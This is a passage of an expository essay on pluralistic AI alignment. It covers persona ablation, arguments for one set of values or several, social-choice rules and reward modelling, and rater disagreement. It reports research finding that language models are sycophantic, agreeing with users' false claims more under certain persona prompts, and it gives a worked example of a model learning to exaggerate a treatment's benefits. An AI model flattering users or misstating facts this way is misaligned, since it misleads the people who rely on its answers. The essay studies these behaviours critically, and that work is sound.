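Finally, information that a probe can read need not affect the answer, so the researcher has to intervene on the persona axis itself. One way is to remove each state's projection on that axis:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u$$

Removing the axis u = (1, 0) turns both (2, 1) and (−1, 1) into (0, 1), which erases the division. If the two personas' answers stay the same, the model was not using the division on this question. If they change, the researcher should remove a random axis for comparison and check that the text is still coherent, because damage to the hidden states can also change answers. A persona axis that doesn't affect the answer to a multiple-choice question may still affect an essay or advice.

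### Sharpening and compression

Zhang and colleagues found more uniform answers and a smaller pool of active neurons after training models on survey responses. This finding may be compatible with the claim that post-training sharpens cultural divisions, because their training differed from ordinary post-training. Their models learned to predict single answers to 31 questions. A persona's country helps only a little with that, so a model can do fairly well by ignoring it. Ordinary post-training covers a wide range of requests, and for some of them a model that ignores a described person or role gives a worse response.

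The measurements also differ. The size of the neuron pool doesn't show whether two personas became more alike, because a model could use the same 100 neurons in a layer for every question while the values of those neurons differed greatly between an Egyptian and an American persona.

A model can also give uniform answers while the gap between its internal states widens. Suppose training moves the two states from (2, 1) and (−1, 1) to (4, 1) and (−2, 1). The distance between the personas on the first axis grows from 3 to 6. If the answer depends only on the second number, the model still gives the same answer for both personas, so a measure of diversity in the text would be 0 before and after training. The two findings would conflict only if they described the same distance in the same model after the same training.

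## Should an aligned model hold one set of values or several?

If a model could reproduce the views of Egyptians, Swedes and Americans without oversimplifying or exaggerating them, its developer would still have to decide when the model should express them. That decision depends partly on facts about models and partly on moral claims that no measurement can establish. Both sides mix the two, so their arguments are easier to assess one premise at a time.

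### The case for several sets of values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, and Sorensen and colleagues supply most of the material for an argument with four premises:

1. People disagree reasonably about some moral questions.
2. A widely used model influences what people think and do about those questions.
3. A model that gives everyone one fixed answer favours some people without the consent of the others.
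4. Developers have a workable alternative.

If all four are true, developers should choose the alternative on those questions. The argument does not apply to questions with only one reasonable answer.

Gabriel takes the premise about reasonable disagreement from the philosopher John Rawls. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone through evidence and reasoning alone. A critic can reply that many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that people in rich countries typically underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. Correcting such mistakes would settle some disputes but not all, because, as *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) observes, people also disagree about which facts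 matter and how.

Deciding which disagreements are reasonable is harder. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if a substantial part of the population accepts it. Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, require a majority to accept it, which could exclude the answers of most religious minorities. Both definitions allow a cruel answer if it is popular enough, unless the developer adds a separate restriction.

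The evidence that models influence users is fairly strong, though it doesn't all favour pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which a model's opinionated advice affected users' later judgments. Agarwal and colleagues cite findings that writing with a model makes the values in people's texts more alike. Users also influence models. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes how post-training makes models accommodate their users, and a model that agrees with everyone can't convert them all to one view. But agreement can also influence users, because people find a claim more believable after hearing it repeated. And if models are very influential, developers have an equally strong reason to keep them from presenting cruelty as one reasonable option among several.

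The premise about consent is the most morally important. Gabriel argues that building AI around a single moral doctrine imposes it on people who reject it, and that with powerful technology this could become a form of domination. Averaging everyone's preferences doesn't solve the problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that averaging sounds democratic but hides legitimate differences between people and groups.

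Kazeev and Phan answer that no neutral option exists. If a model lists five positions on divorce, a believer sees her church's teaching presented as one opinion among five, and she didn't consent to that either. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral and claim only that it is fairer. This is plausible if a list of positions leaves people freer to keep their own view than a single answer does. Gabriel looks for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different religious or philosophical reasons. A fixed answer with that kind of support imposes little on anyone.

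Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give consent an even larger role in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. As Kazeev and Phan summarize it, the paper rejects the idea that alignment means matching people's preferences and argues that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate the standards a system must meet. Kazeev and Phan object that the outcome may endorse bribery if some parties to the negotiation approve of it. A defender of negotiation can reply that people harmed by bribery are also stakeholders and have no reason to agree to it.

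The weakest premise at present is that pluralistic alignment is workable. Shetty and colleagues list dozens of methods for making models pluralistic, but Agarwal and colleagues' adapted models lost most of the variation between countries. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that pluralistic methods replace one contested target with many, and a model that applies one standard erratically is unlikely to apply several more consistently. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 91 artificial prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between affected people or missing information. The models recognized the difficulty and handled it appropriately in only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses, or 27.2 percent counting partial successes.

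However, a model can describe the main positions on a question even if it can't predict what percentage of Brazilians hold each one, so pluralists don't need it to imitate every group accurately. Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat already gave both sides of many controversies.

### The case for one set

Kazeev and Phan defend a single standard for only part of what a model does. They want every model to be competent, accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law, whatever the local population prefers. In their view, what people want on reflection differs from what they reward in the moment. For example, users say they want honesty but give better ratings to models that agree with them.

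One argument for a single set of values is consistency. A model that condemns bribery to a Swedish user but excuses it to a Lebanese one seems inconsistent. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) responds with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that basic human values conflict and that people sometimes can't reconcile them. On this view, any system that reflects human values will contain contradictions.

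Berlin's idea explains why a model might describe two incompatible ideals, but it doesn't justify answers that change with the order of the options. A model is consistent, in the useful sense, if its answers differ only when the cases differ in a relevant way. This doesn't require one answer for everybody, since the same principle can lead to different advice for two users whose parents have very different pensions.

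Accountability is a better argument. Users, researchers and regulators can check a model against a published standard and object to parts of it. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish numbered versions of their standards, with reasons, so that affected communities can challenge them. By contrast, a model trained on ratings reflects whichever annotators the budget covered. But a published standard can represent very few people. Gabriel cites an analysis by Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, in which companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Developers of a pluralistic model could also publish the positions it presents and their rules for choosing them, so accountability favours explicit rules whether they lead to one answer or several.

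The strongest reason for a common limit is the protection of basic rights. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 percent of adults believe a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. A model that adapted faithfully to local values would recommend hitting children in places where most parents believe this. Gabriel, whose argument about domination supports the pluralists, agrees that developers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices even where most people support those practices.

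But basic rights leave most questions open. Gabriel notes that duties not to harm people have wide support but cover only some situations, while rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. For example, a right to physical safety rules out advice to hit a child but doesn't determine whether the child should go to a religious school.

The remaining argument is about sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes agreement with false claims, uncritical agreement with a user's judgments, and agreement with a user's feelings. On moral questions, a model that adapts to each user's values can look just like one that agrees uncritically. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that the boundary between sycophancy and personalization is unclear.

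Pluralism doesn't require a model to mirror its user, though. A devout user who asks an Overton-pluralistic model about divorce will read secular positions too. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* treats the ability to maintain a view under pressure as part of pluralism. If the model does change its answer, the user should be able to tell whether an argument or mere insistence caused the change. The objection therefore applies mainly to models that adopt a user's presumed values without being asked.

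### The alignment floor

*The Alignment Floor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persona prompts make models more sycophantic. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Amazon's Nova Lite under seven conditions, including personas for the Big Five personality traits (such as extraversion and agreeableness) and a sceptic who questions the user's claims. The experiment had five tasks and 1,800 runs.

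Claude was sycophantic in about 15 percent of cases under every condition. Nova Lite's rate was 30 percent in the control condition, 50 percent with the extraverted persona and 5 percent with the sceptic. For a model m, let S(m, p) be its rate of sycophancy under persona p. The size of the gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{floor}}(m)=\max_p S(m,p)-\min_p S(m,p)$$

This was 5 percentage points for Claude and 45 for Nova Lite. A small value means that personas hardly affect the model's sycophancy, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe such a model as having an alignment floor.

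The first version, from April 2026, is subtitled *When Persona Customization Is Safe*, and its abstract describes the strongly aligned model as a stable platform on which rich personalization is safe. The revised version is subtitled *How Persona Customization Breaks Safety in Weakly-Aligned LLMs* and presents the experiment as a case study. It claims only that at least one strongly aligned model has a small gap and at least one lightly aligned model has a large one. Both versions report 1,800 runs and the same main rates, but the researchers infer less from them in the revision. The revised claim fits the experiment better, because two models from different companies differ in much more than the strength of their alignment training.

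Some of the effects could be due to chance. The rates in the abstracts are all multiples of 5 percent, as they would be with 20 runs per condition. If there were 20, Nova Lite was sycophantic in 10 runs with the extraverted persona and 6 in the control condition. A difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time even if the persona had no effect. The difference between the extraverted persona and the sceptic (10 runs and 1) is much less likely to be due to chance, though these are the highest and lowest of the seven conditions.

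The gap also doesn't measure how sycophantic a model is overall. A model that agreed with every false claim under every persona would have a gap of 0, the best possible score. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found baseline sycophancy rates from 12 to 100 percent in 13 models with publicly available weights, so developers should report the baseline along with the gap.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* and *The Alignment Floor* also differ on agreeableness. In *The Alignment Floor*, the agreeable persona raised Nova Lite's sycophancy less than any other Big Five persona did. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* linked agreeable personas to more sycophancy across its 13 models, but the strength of the link varied greatly between models. Both results support testing each model separately. The first version of *The Alignment Floor* also reports a correlation of only 0.006 between the effects of personas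 on its two models, though a low correlation is unsurprising for sycophancy because Claude's rate barely changed.

Personality instructions are a poor substitute for cultural personas, and neither study shows what happens when a model adopts the presumed values of a Nigerian Catholic. Studies of personalization are somewhat more relevant. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models agreed with users more when given a stored profile of them, although such context did not have this effect in GPT-5.1. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalized models challenged users' assumptions more when giving advice, but abandoned their own positions more readily when acting as a social peer. Demographic information alone did not explain these effects. Some kinds of customization therefore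 risk sycophancy, but the evidence doesn't show that representing several sets of values causes it.

### From describing a belief to endorsing it

Suppose a survey finds that 80 percent of people in a country think adult children should live near their parents. A model that reports this figure makes a factual claim, but the figure alone doesn't support the moral claim that a user from that country would be wrong to move away. As Gabriel points out, nobody can work out what people ought to do just from what they believe, because their beliefs could be mistaken.

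The survey supports the advice only with a further premise. Relativists would say that a group's belief makes something right for its members. This implies that the 20 percent who disagree are wrong by definition, and that someone who belongs to two groups with opposite beliefs has contradictory duties. A more modest premise is that widespread belief in a custom is evidence that it serves people well. Gabriel suggests that aligning AI with a community's moral beliefs may be prudent because shared values help people cooperate. But other evidence can outweigh a widespread belief, including reports from people the custom harms.

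The most promising premise is that a model should help people live by their own values. This supports advice that fits the user's values, but the survey only roughly indicates what those are.

Survey questions can also measure something other than approval. Kazeev and Phan list majority values that conflict with their standard, including the finding that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt consider it common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. But someone who says a practice is common may be complaining about it. Kazeev and Phan's figures on bribery are better evidence of approval, since fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe was never justifiable.

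Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake when they built PLURAL. They sorted 59 groups of survey questions into beliefs about what people ought to do, beliefs about how the world is, and personal practices, and kept only the 41 groups in the first category. This removes questions such as whether elections are fair, but it doesn't justify giving the remaining answers as advice. A respondent who thinks that everyone should pray may not want a chatbot to tell people so, and the survey had no question about that.

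The evaluation of their models has a similar limit. Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators only which response was more typical of their country, and deliberately did not ask which one they agreed with. The result is evidence that the models describe national values better, but it doesn't show whether the evaluators would want such advice for themselves.

### Three test cases

**Assisted dying** is legal under certain conditions in some countries and a crime in others. Accurate information can settle disputes about what the law allows or how often doctors refuse a request, but not about how much weight to give a patient's choice, the sanctity of life or the risk that relatives put pressure on sick people. The pluralists' premises all apply here as well as they do anywhere. Kazeev and Phan's position leads to a similar result, because they allow variation where no external benchmark makes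 one side correct and neither side requires inaccuracy, dishonesty, incompetence or lawbreaking. The general moral question fits this description, so a model should explain the main positions and be accurate about the law.

Someone who asks because they want to die needs a different response. If they are in crisis, their safety has to come first, and a balanced list of positions would be a serious failure. A model therefore has to judge what kind of request it has received before it can apply either theory of values.

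The World Values Survey asks respondents how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife. Kazeev and Phan estimate that at least hundreds of millions of people accept it under some circumstances. If popularity were enough to make an answer reasonable, an Overton-pluralistic model would have to include this one. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this by allowing restrictions for safety, but then only the safety restriction excludes the answer. The pluralists' own premise about consent gives a better reason to exclude it, because the practice uses force against women who have not agreed to it. Bao and colleagues define legitimate stakeholders partly as people whose welfare and rights a decision affects, which on this question means wives above all.

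Kazeev and Phan reach the right answer on domestic violence, but their standard doesn't clearly imply it. None of its four elements is a right to physical safety. Where the law tolerates domestic violence, a model could be accurate, honest and lawful while calling it justified. They also write that matters such as gender roles have no external benchmark, which seems to make this a question on which models may vary. Competence might rule out calling the violence justified if advice has to produce good outcomes, but then someone has to make the moral judgment that the wife's injuries count for more than the husband's authority.

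Gabriel's proposal to align AI with human rights deals more directly with wife-beating, since those rights include protection from violence. He suggests that there may be a global overlapping consensus on these rights. But the fact that some people accept wife-beating is evidence that this consensus has gaps, so a rule against it can't rest on agreement alone. The rule rests on the premise that women and men are equal. Developers who adopt it are imposing that premise on some users, and they should do so openly. A researcher estimating public opinion still needs a model that reproduces the survey figures, however unpleasant they are.

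Suppose a young woman writes in Spanish that a company abroad has offered her a job and her parents want her to stay. The model can only guess her culture. If it has one fixed set of values, it might tell her to follow her ambitions, which assumes an individualism she may not share. Kazeev and Phan call advice incompetent if it makes that assumption or ignores how much some cultures rely on family in old age. They prefer that the model ask for missing context, but also suggest inferring it from the user's location, language and earlier messages.

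The guess is less informative than it looks. Suppose 70 percent of people in country X would put the family first and 30 percent of people elsewhere would. If the language makes it 60 percent likely that the user comes from X, the probability that she would put the family first is

$$0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3=0.54$$

This is barely better than a coin toss. Someone who asks for advice is also unlikely to be typical of the group, since people who fully accept a custom have less reason to ask about it. A model that adopts the country's usual view could therefore support her parents' position on the question she is unsure about. And if the model behaves like those Zhong and colleagues tested, it will place her closer to the typical member than she is.

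Guesses about practical circumstances are safer than guesses about values. The model can mention that visa rules and pensions may affect the decision, say what it has assumed, and ask the user how much her parents depend on her and what she wants. Pluralists and defenders of a single standard can both accept this response. They differ only if she replies that in her family a daughter simply obeys. A pluralist would then help her think through the decision within that commitment. A defender of a single standard could do the same, as long as nobody is forcing her.

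### Positions in between

Nearly everyone in this debate wants a model that can vary its answers within limits. Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed core of values and three levels of adaptation. They argue that models should adapt freely on matters such as language, formality and holidays, present the range of reasonable views on genuine trade-offs such as individualism against collectivism, and never adapt in ways that violate the core.

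The core differs mathematically from an ordinary training objective. A common method adds up scores for different qualities, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose usefulness has a weight of 0.7 and honesty a weight of 0.3, and exaggerating how well a treatment works persuades more patients to take it. The exaggeration scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for honesty, for a total of 0.70. The honest answer scores 0.5 and 1, for a total of 0.65, so the model learns to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan want honesty to be a constraint instead:

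$$y^*=\arg\max_{y\in F} C(y)$$

Here C(y) is the competence of a response y, and F contains only accurate, honest and lawful responses. The exaggeration isn't in F, so its usefulness can't make up for its dishonesty. If F contains no helpful response, the model refuses. Gabriel warned in 2020 that methods for training under constraints needed a complete specification in advance and tended to satisfy the constraints only approximately.

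Critics object that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are a set of Western Enlightenment values. Kazeev and Phan admit that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that each value can be judged by something other than popularity. For example, accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results. This reply works well for accuracy but is less convincing for lawfulness, because a government can require a model to endorse a false claim, and then no response is both lawful and honest. Kazeev and Phan write that developers then have to obey or leave the market.

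*Positive Alignment* (2026) starts instead from values that recur across many cultures, including bodily and psychological safety, relationships and the ability to make one's own choices. This core would exclude wife-beating, but people who share a broad value can still disagree about what it means. Jobin and colleagues found five principles recurring in the 84 documents they analysed, but the documents differed substantially on what the principles meant and to whom they applied. People can agree on fairness, for example, but disagree about whether it concerns only procedures or also who ends up better off.

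Presenting the range of views suits a general question about assisted dying. It works less well when a model has to act. An assistant asked to book a care home for someone's father can explain both sides of the decision beforehand, but it must then either book the room or not. Presenting poorly chosen views can also create false balance.

Adopting a view only on request best respects users' consent, because they choose the perspective and know that it is a perspective. "Explain how a Catholic theologian would approach this" is a clear request, and the model can answer it without endorsing Catholicism. But many users never make such a request, so the model's default position still matters. Users can also ask for a perspective just to hear their own opinion repeated. Some perspectives also remain off limits, so the model still needs a core set of values.

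The three approaches work best together, and Bao and colleagues propose an order for combining them. Hard constraints such as safety and privacy come first. If important information is missing, the model asks for it or declines to answer. If legitimate stakeholders still disagree, the model presents several positions, adapts to a legitimate context or refers the matter to a process that includes the people affected. In the family case, the model would ask the young woman a question before choosing any set of values.

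### What persona experiments can contribute

Experiments with personas are the most direct evidence on whether a workable alternative exists. The flattening and caricature they find weaken the case for models that imitate groups, whether by adopting one group's views on request or by reproducing the mix of views in a population. These problems matter less for a model that sets out several positions without attributing them to countries. Testing such a model would require checking whether people who hold each position recognize their own view in the response.

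Comparing a model's default answers with survey responses shows whose views a fixed answer would favour, but not whether that advantage is unfair. If a model's default is closer to one country's answers on whether vaccines are safe, the default may be more accurate. Surveys can establish that people disagree, but not that both sides are reasonable. No persona score can determine whether a right should override a majority.

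Persona experiments also do not measure influence, because no real user takes part in them. Researchers could randomly assign people to a model that gives a verdict, a model that gives the range of views, or no model, and compare their opinions weeks later. If the range of views changed people's opinions as much as the verdict did, the claim that giving the range leaves people freer would lose much of its support.

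Even success at role play may have little bearing on a model's defaults. Kazeev and Phan cite work by Han and colleagues, which found that prompted values and a model's intrinsic values depended on different internal mechanisms. If that holds generally, a model could play an Egyptian convincingly and still give Egyptians the same advice as before when it isn't asked to play a role.

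## Choosing between groups that disagree

A developer who wants a model to represent several sets of values still has to decide whose values count and how much weight each group gets. An Overton-pluralistic response can list only so many views. A distributionally pluralistic model copies the proportions of a population that someone has to choose. A steerable model needs a default for users who name no perspective. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use this theory instead of improvising their own methods.

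### Three replies and three winners

Take the young woman whose parents want her to turn down a job abroad, and suppose a model can send only one of three replies. Reply A tells her to put her family first. Reply B asks what she wants and how much her parents depend on her. Reply C tells her to take the job. A panel of raters ranks them as follows:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
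| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | C | B | A |
| 25% | B | C | A |

If the reply with the most first choices wins, the model sends A, which 60 percent of the raters rank last. The Borda count gives a reply 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. For every 100 raters, B gets 125 points, C gets 95 and A gets 80, so B wins. Instant runoff voting drops the reply with the fewest first choices, which is B, and transfers its votes to C, those raters' second choice. C then beats A by 60 to 40.

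Three common rules therefore pick three different replies from the same rankings. B would also beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, since 60 percent prefer it to A and 65 percent prefer it to C. Social choice theorists call an option that wins every such vote the Condorcet winner. Some sets of rankings don't have a Condorcet winner. If a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

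In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for three or more options can meet four modest requirements at once. The rule would have to turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, decide between two options using only people's preferences between those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual response is to let people's views of other options affect the choice between two. The Borda count does this.

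Another way to handle a cycle is to pick the reply at random, using probabilities that no other mixture of replies can beat on average. This method, known as a maximal lottery, gives each reply a probability of one third in the cyclic example. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called Nash learning from human feedback that aims at the same result. A maximal lottery differs from distributional pluralism, though both can involve randomness. With the rankings in the table, a maximal lottery always picks B, the Condorcet winner, while a model that matched people's first choices would pick A 40 percent of the time.

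### What ordinary preference training computes

Developers who train a model on human preferences don't usually think of it as an election. The reward model gives every reply y a score r(y), based on raters' choices between pairs of replies. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

$$P(y\succ z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

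The formula assumes that raters share one underlying scale of quality and that their disagreements are noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when raters really do want different things. They proved that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each reply, the scores rank replies by their Borda count. For this purpose the Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers the reply to another one:

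- B: (0.60 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.625
- C: (0.60 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.475
- A: (0.40 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.400

These are the earlier points divided by 200. Ordinary preference training would therefore favour B, as long as raters see every pair equally often.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the ideal case, the trained model's probabilities π depend on the original model's probabilities and a setting β, which controls how strongly training pursues the reward:

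$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Fitting the formula to the example gives B a score about 0.41 above C's and 0.61 above A's. If the original model gave all three replies equally often, β = 1 produces B 45 percent of the time, C 30 percent and A 25 percent. At β = 10, B's share rises to 98 percent. A and C, the favourites of 75 percent of the raters, almost disappear, although the scores have not changed. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse.

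The Borda count favors replies that most people find acceptable. That works well here because B is a sensible question, but a vague reply that nobody minds can also beat two clear ones that each have strong supporters and strong opponents. Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many pairwise contests they win. A 51 percent majority then counts as much as a 99 percent majority.

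Real reward models can depart from both rules because they score all replies with one set of parameters and can't adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in specially constructed cases, such a model can score one reply below another even though every rater prefers the first.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of its users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance (−1 on some scale of benefit), while for the other 20 percent it makes a large difference (+20). Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 3.2, but 80 percent of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot is trained not to mention it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also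 warn that a model that gave intense preferences their full weight could end up serving whoever holds the most extreme views.

Their own proposal is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the text of the reply explained 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77 percent on the harmlessness half, but only 53 percent on the combined data. The model had no information about which instructions the raters had received, so the drop shows that a developer can detect this kind of disagreement without knowing its source, though it doesn't show which side should prevail.

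Raters who understand the rule may also have a reason to misreport their views. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5, but a rating of 0 pulls the average down to 4, closer to what the rater wants. The median is 6 either way, so it gives no such incentive. Misreporting can also backfire. If the 35 percent who favour C all move B to last place, A, the reply they like least, wins the Borda count with 115 points.

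### Protecting the worst-off group

When raters belong to groups with different preferences, ordinary training averages the groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the preference that the reward model learns as

$$p(y\succ z)=\sum_u \eta_u\,p_u(y\succ z)$$

Here pᵤ is the share of group u that prefers y to z, and η is that group's share of the feedback. The weights therefore depend on who provided ratings rather than on a deliberate choice. A group that makes up 30 percent of users but provides 5 percent of the ratings gets a weight of 0.05.

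Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_u F_u(\pi)$$

F is how well the model π does under group u's reward model. The method sorts raters into clusters by their choices, so it doesn't need group labels. It then fits a reward model to each cluster, sorts the raters again using the new models, and repeats. In one experiment with film reviews, a majority wanted positive responses and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward gave very positive responses and ignored length.

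If we use Borda points to measure satisfaction, this rule also chooses B in the example, because A and C each leave some group with 0 points while B gives every group at least 1. But the points reflect only the order of the replies. For the 40 percent, B might be nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater can't show how strong preferences are. If half of the raters choose each reply, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong opposite views. Under fairly mild assumptions, a second comparison from each rater is enough to distinguish these cases.

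The rule can also leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose one reply scores 10 for 99 percent of users and 3 for the remaining 1 percent, while another scores 4 for everybody. Protecting the worst-off group means choosing the second reply, which lowers the average score from 9.93 to 4. Whether that is right depends on what is at stake. Most people would accept the loss if a score of 3 meant that the reply put someone in danger, but few would if it meant that someone found the tone too informal.

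Experiments suggest that other training rules can raise the lowest group score more than training on that score directly. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares rules for combining scores from groups that keep their data separate. In one comparison, training on the lowest score made the groups' scores almost equal (0.99 on a fairness index where 1 is perfect), but the lowest score was 0.28. A rule that adjusted the groups' weights during training produced a slightly higher lowest score, 0.31, with slightly lower fairness, 0.97. *APPA* (2026) reports the same trade-off for three models on international survey questions. Equal scores are therefore a poor goal by themselves, since a model can reach them by serving every group badly.

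Some rules lie between maximizing the average across groups and maximizing the outcome for the worst-off group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how a developer should divide a limited amount of feedback among groups. It proves that maximizing the unweighted average can leave one group with almost nothing, even when there is enough feedback to meet both groups' minimum needs. Weighting the groups can correct this. Another parameter shifts the rule towards the worst-off group, and at high enough values the weights no longer affect the outcome.

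### Splitting one perspective into two

Suppose a developer gives equal weight to three perspectives on assisted dying, which it labels religious, medical and libertarian. If it then divides the religious perspective into Christian and Muslim and weights all four perspectives equally, the religious share of the influence rises from a third to a half, even though nobody has changed their mind and the number of believers is the same.

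Weighting perspectives by the number of people who hold them solves this problem, because the two halves of a split group have the same total weight as the whole. But a view held by 2 percent of people then gets only 2 percent of the influence, which equal weighting was supposed to prevent. Adding exact copies of a group doesn't affect a rule that protects the worst-off group either, since the lowest score stays the same. That rule still depends heavily on how the groups are drawn, because a badly served minority inside a larger group goes unnoticed until someone separates it from the rest.

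The same thing happens with replies. Add a fourth reply to the example, a slightly clumsier version of C, and assume that every rater places it just below C. With four replies the points run from 3 to 0. C now wins the Borda count with 195 points to B's 190, because for the 35 percent who favour C the copy sits between C and B and widens the gap. (If raters were evenly divided over which version of C was better, each version would get 145 points and B would still win.)

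Language models are especially prone to this, since they can produce any number of paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. It requires a measure of similarity, which can settle a moral question without anyone noticing. A program that compares wording might treat Catholic and Orthodox teaching on divorce as one answer, although the two churches disagree about remarriage.

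In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list several perspectives in one response. They rewarded the models mainly for covering a reference list of perspectives, but some lists contained duplicates. If two of the five entries on a list express the same view, a response that omits that view loses twice as much reward as one that omits any other. In their source data, 48 percent of the samples were free of duplicates, and filtering raised this to 90.8 percent. They also matched each perspective in a response to at most one entry, and rewarded the models for not repeating themselves.

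After training, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7 on a test of how well its responses covered a list of reference perspectives. The same model scored 27.2 when it was simply asked for several perspectives. But another model wrote the list and people only reviewed it afterwards, so it may omit views that people hold.

### Countries and overlapping groups

Developers often group people by country because surveys report results that way. They then have to decide whether to give equal weight to each country or to each person. Weighting countries equally gives each person in Iceland more than 3,000 times as much influence as each person in India, while weighting people equally leaves Iceland with almost no influence.

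A country is also a rough substitute for a culture. Religious and linguistic communities cross borders, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating country, language, values and practices as interchangeable. Depending on the question, a Tamil speaker in Sri Lanka may have more in common with one in India than with a Sinhala speaker in Colombo.

Smaller groups create a different difficulty, because people belong to several at once. Wu and Bodhwani give the formula that combines groups into a population:

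$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_g w_g\,P(y\mid x,g)$$

The weight w is the group's share of the population, and the formula works only if everybody belongs to exactly one group. A town of 100 people might have 50 women and 20 Muslims, 10 of whom are women. A developer who wants to hear from both groups gives women half the influence and Muslims the other half. Each non-Muslim woman has 1 percent of the total influence, each Muslim man has 2.5 percent, and each Muslim woman has 3.5 percent because she counts in both groups. The 40 non-Muslim men have none.

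Dividing the town into four separate groups (Muslim women, Muslim men, other women and other men) removes the double counting. But each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups, which brings back the problem of small samples.

Developers can instead collect the feedback first and then group people who answer alike, as Chakraborty and colleagues do. This avoids assuming that all Egyptians agree. But the resulting groups have no names, and their members don't know they belong to them, so nobody can speak for a group or object to how the developer defined it.

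Conitzer and colleagues raise the possibility of separate AI systems for different countries or opinion groups, but they point out that a government may need one system for all its citizens and that systems with competing goals could come into conflict. A national system would still need a rule for disagreements within its country. A less drastic option is to combine several replies that together represent the raters into one Overton-pluralistic response. In the ranking example, a response containing A and C would include the first choice of 75 percent of raters.

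### How much the choice of raters matters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Ali, Zhao and colleagues directly tested what happens when different people do the rating. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety training so that participants would see a wide range of behaviour.

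People who rated the same response disagreed in about 85 percent of cases. Men rated responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. The 18 and 44 percent figures come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than a difference in points. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal. Every group Ali and colleagues tested scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure of agreement about toxicity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

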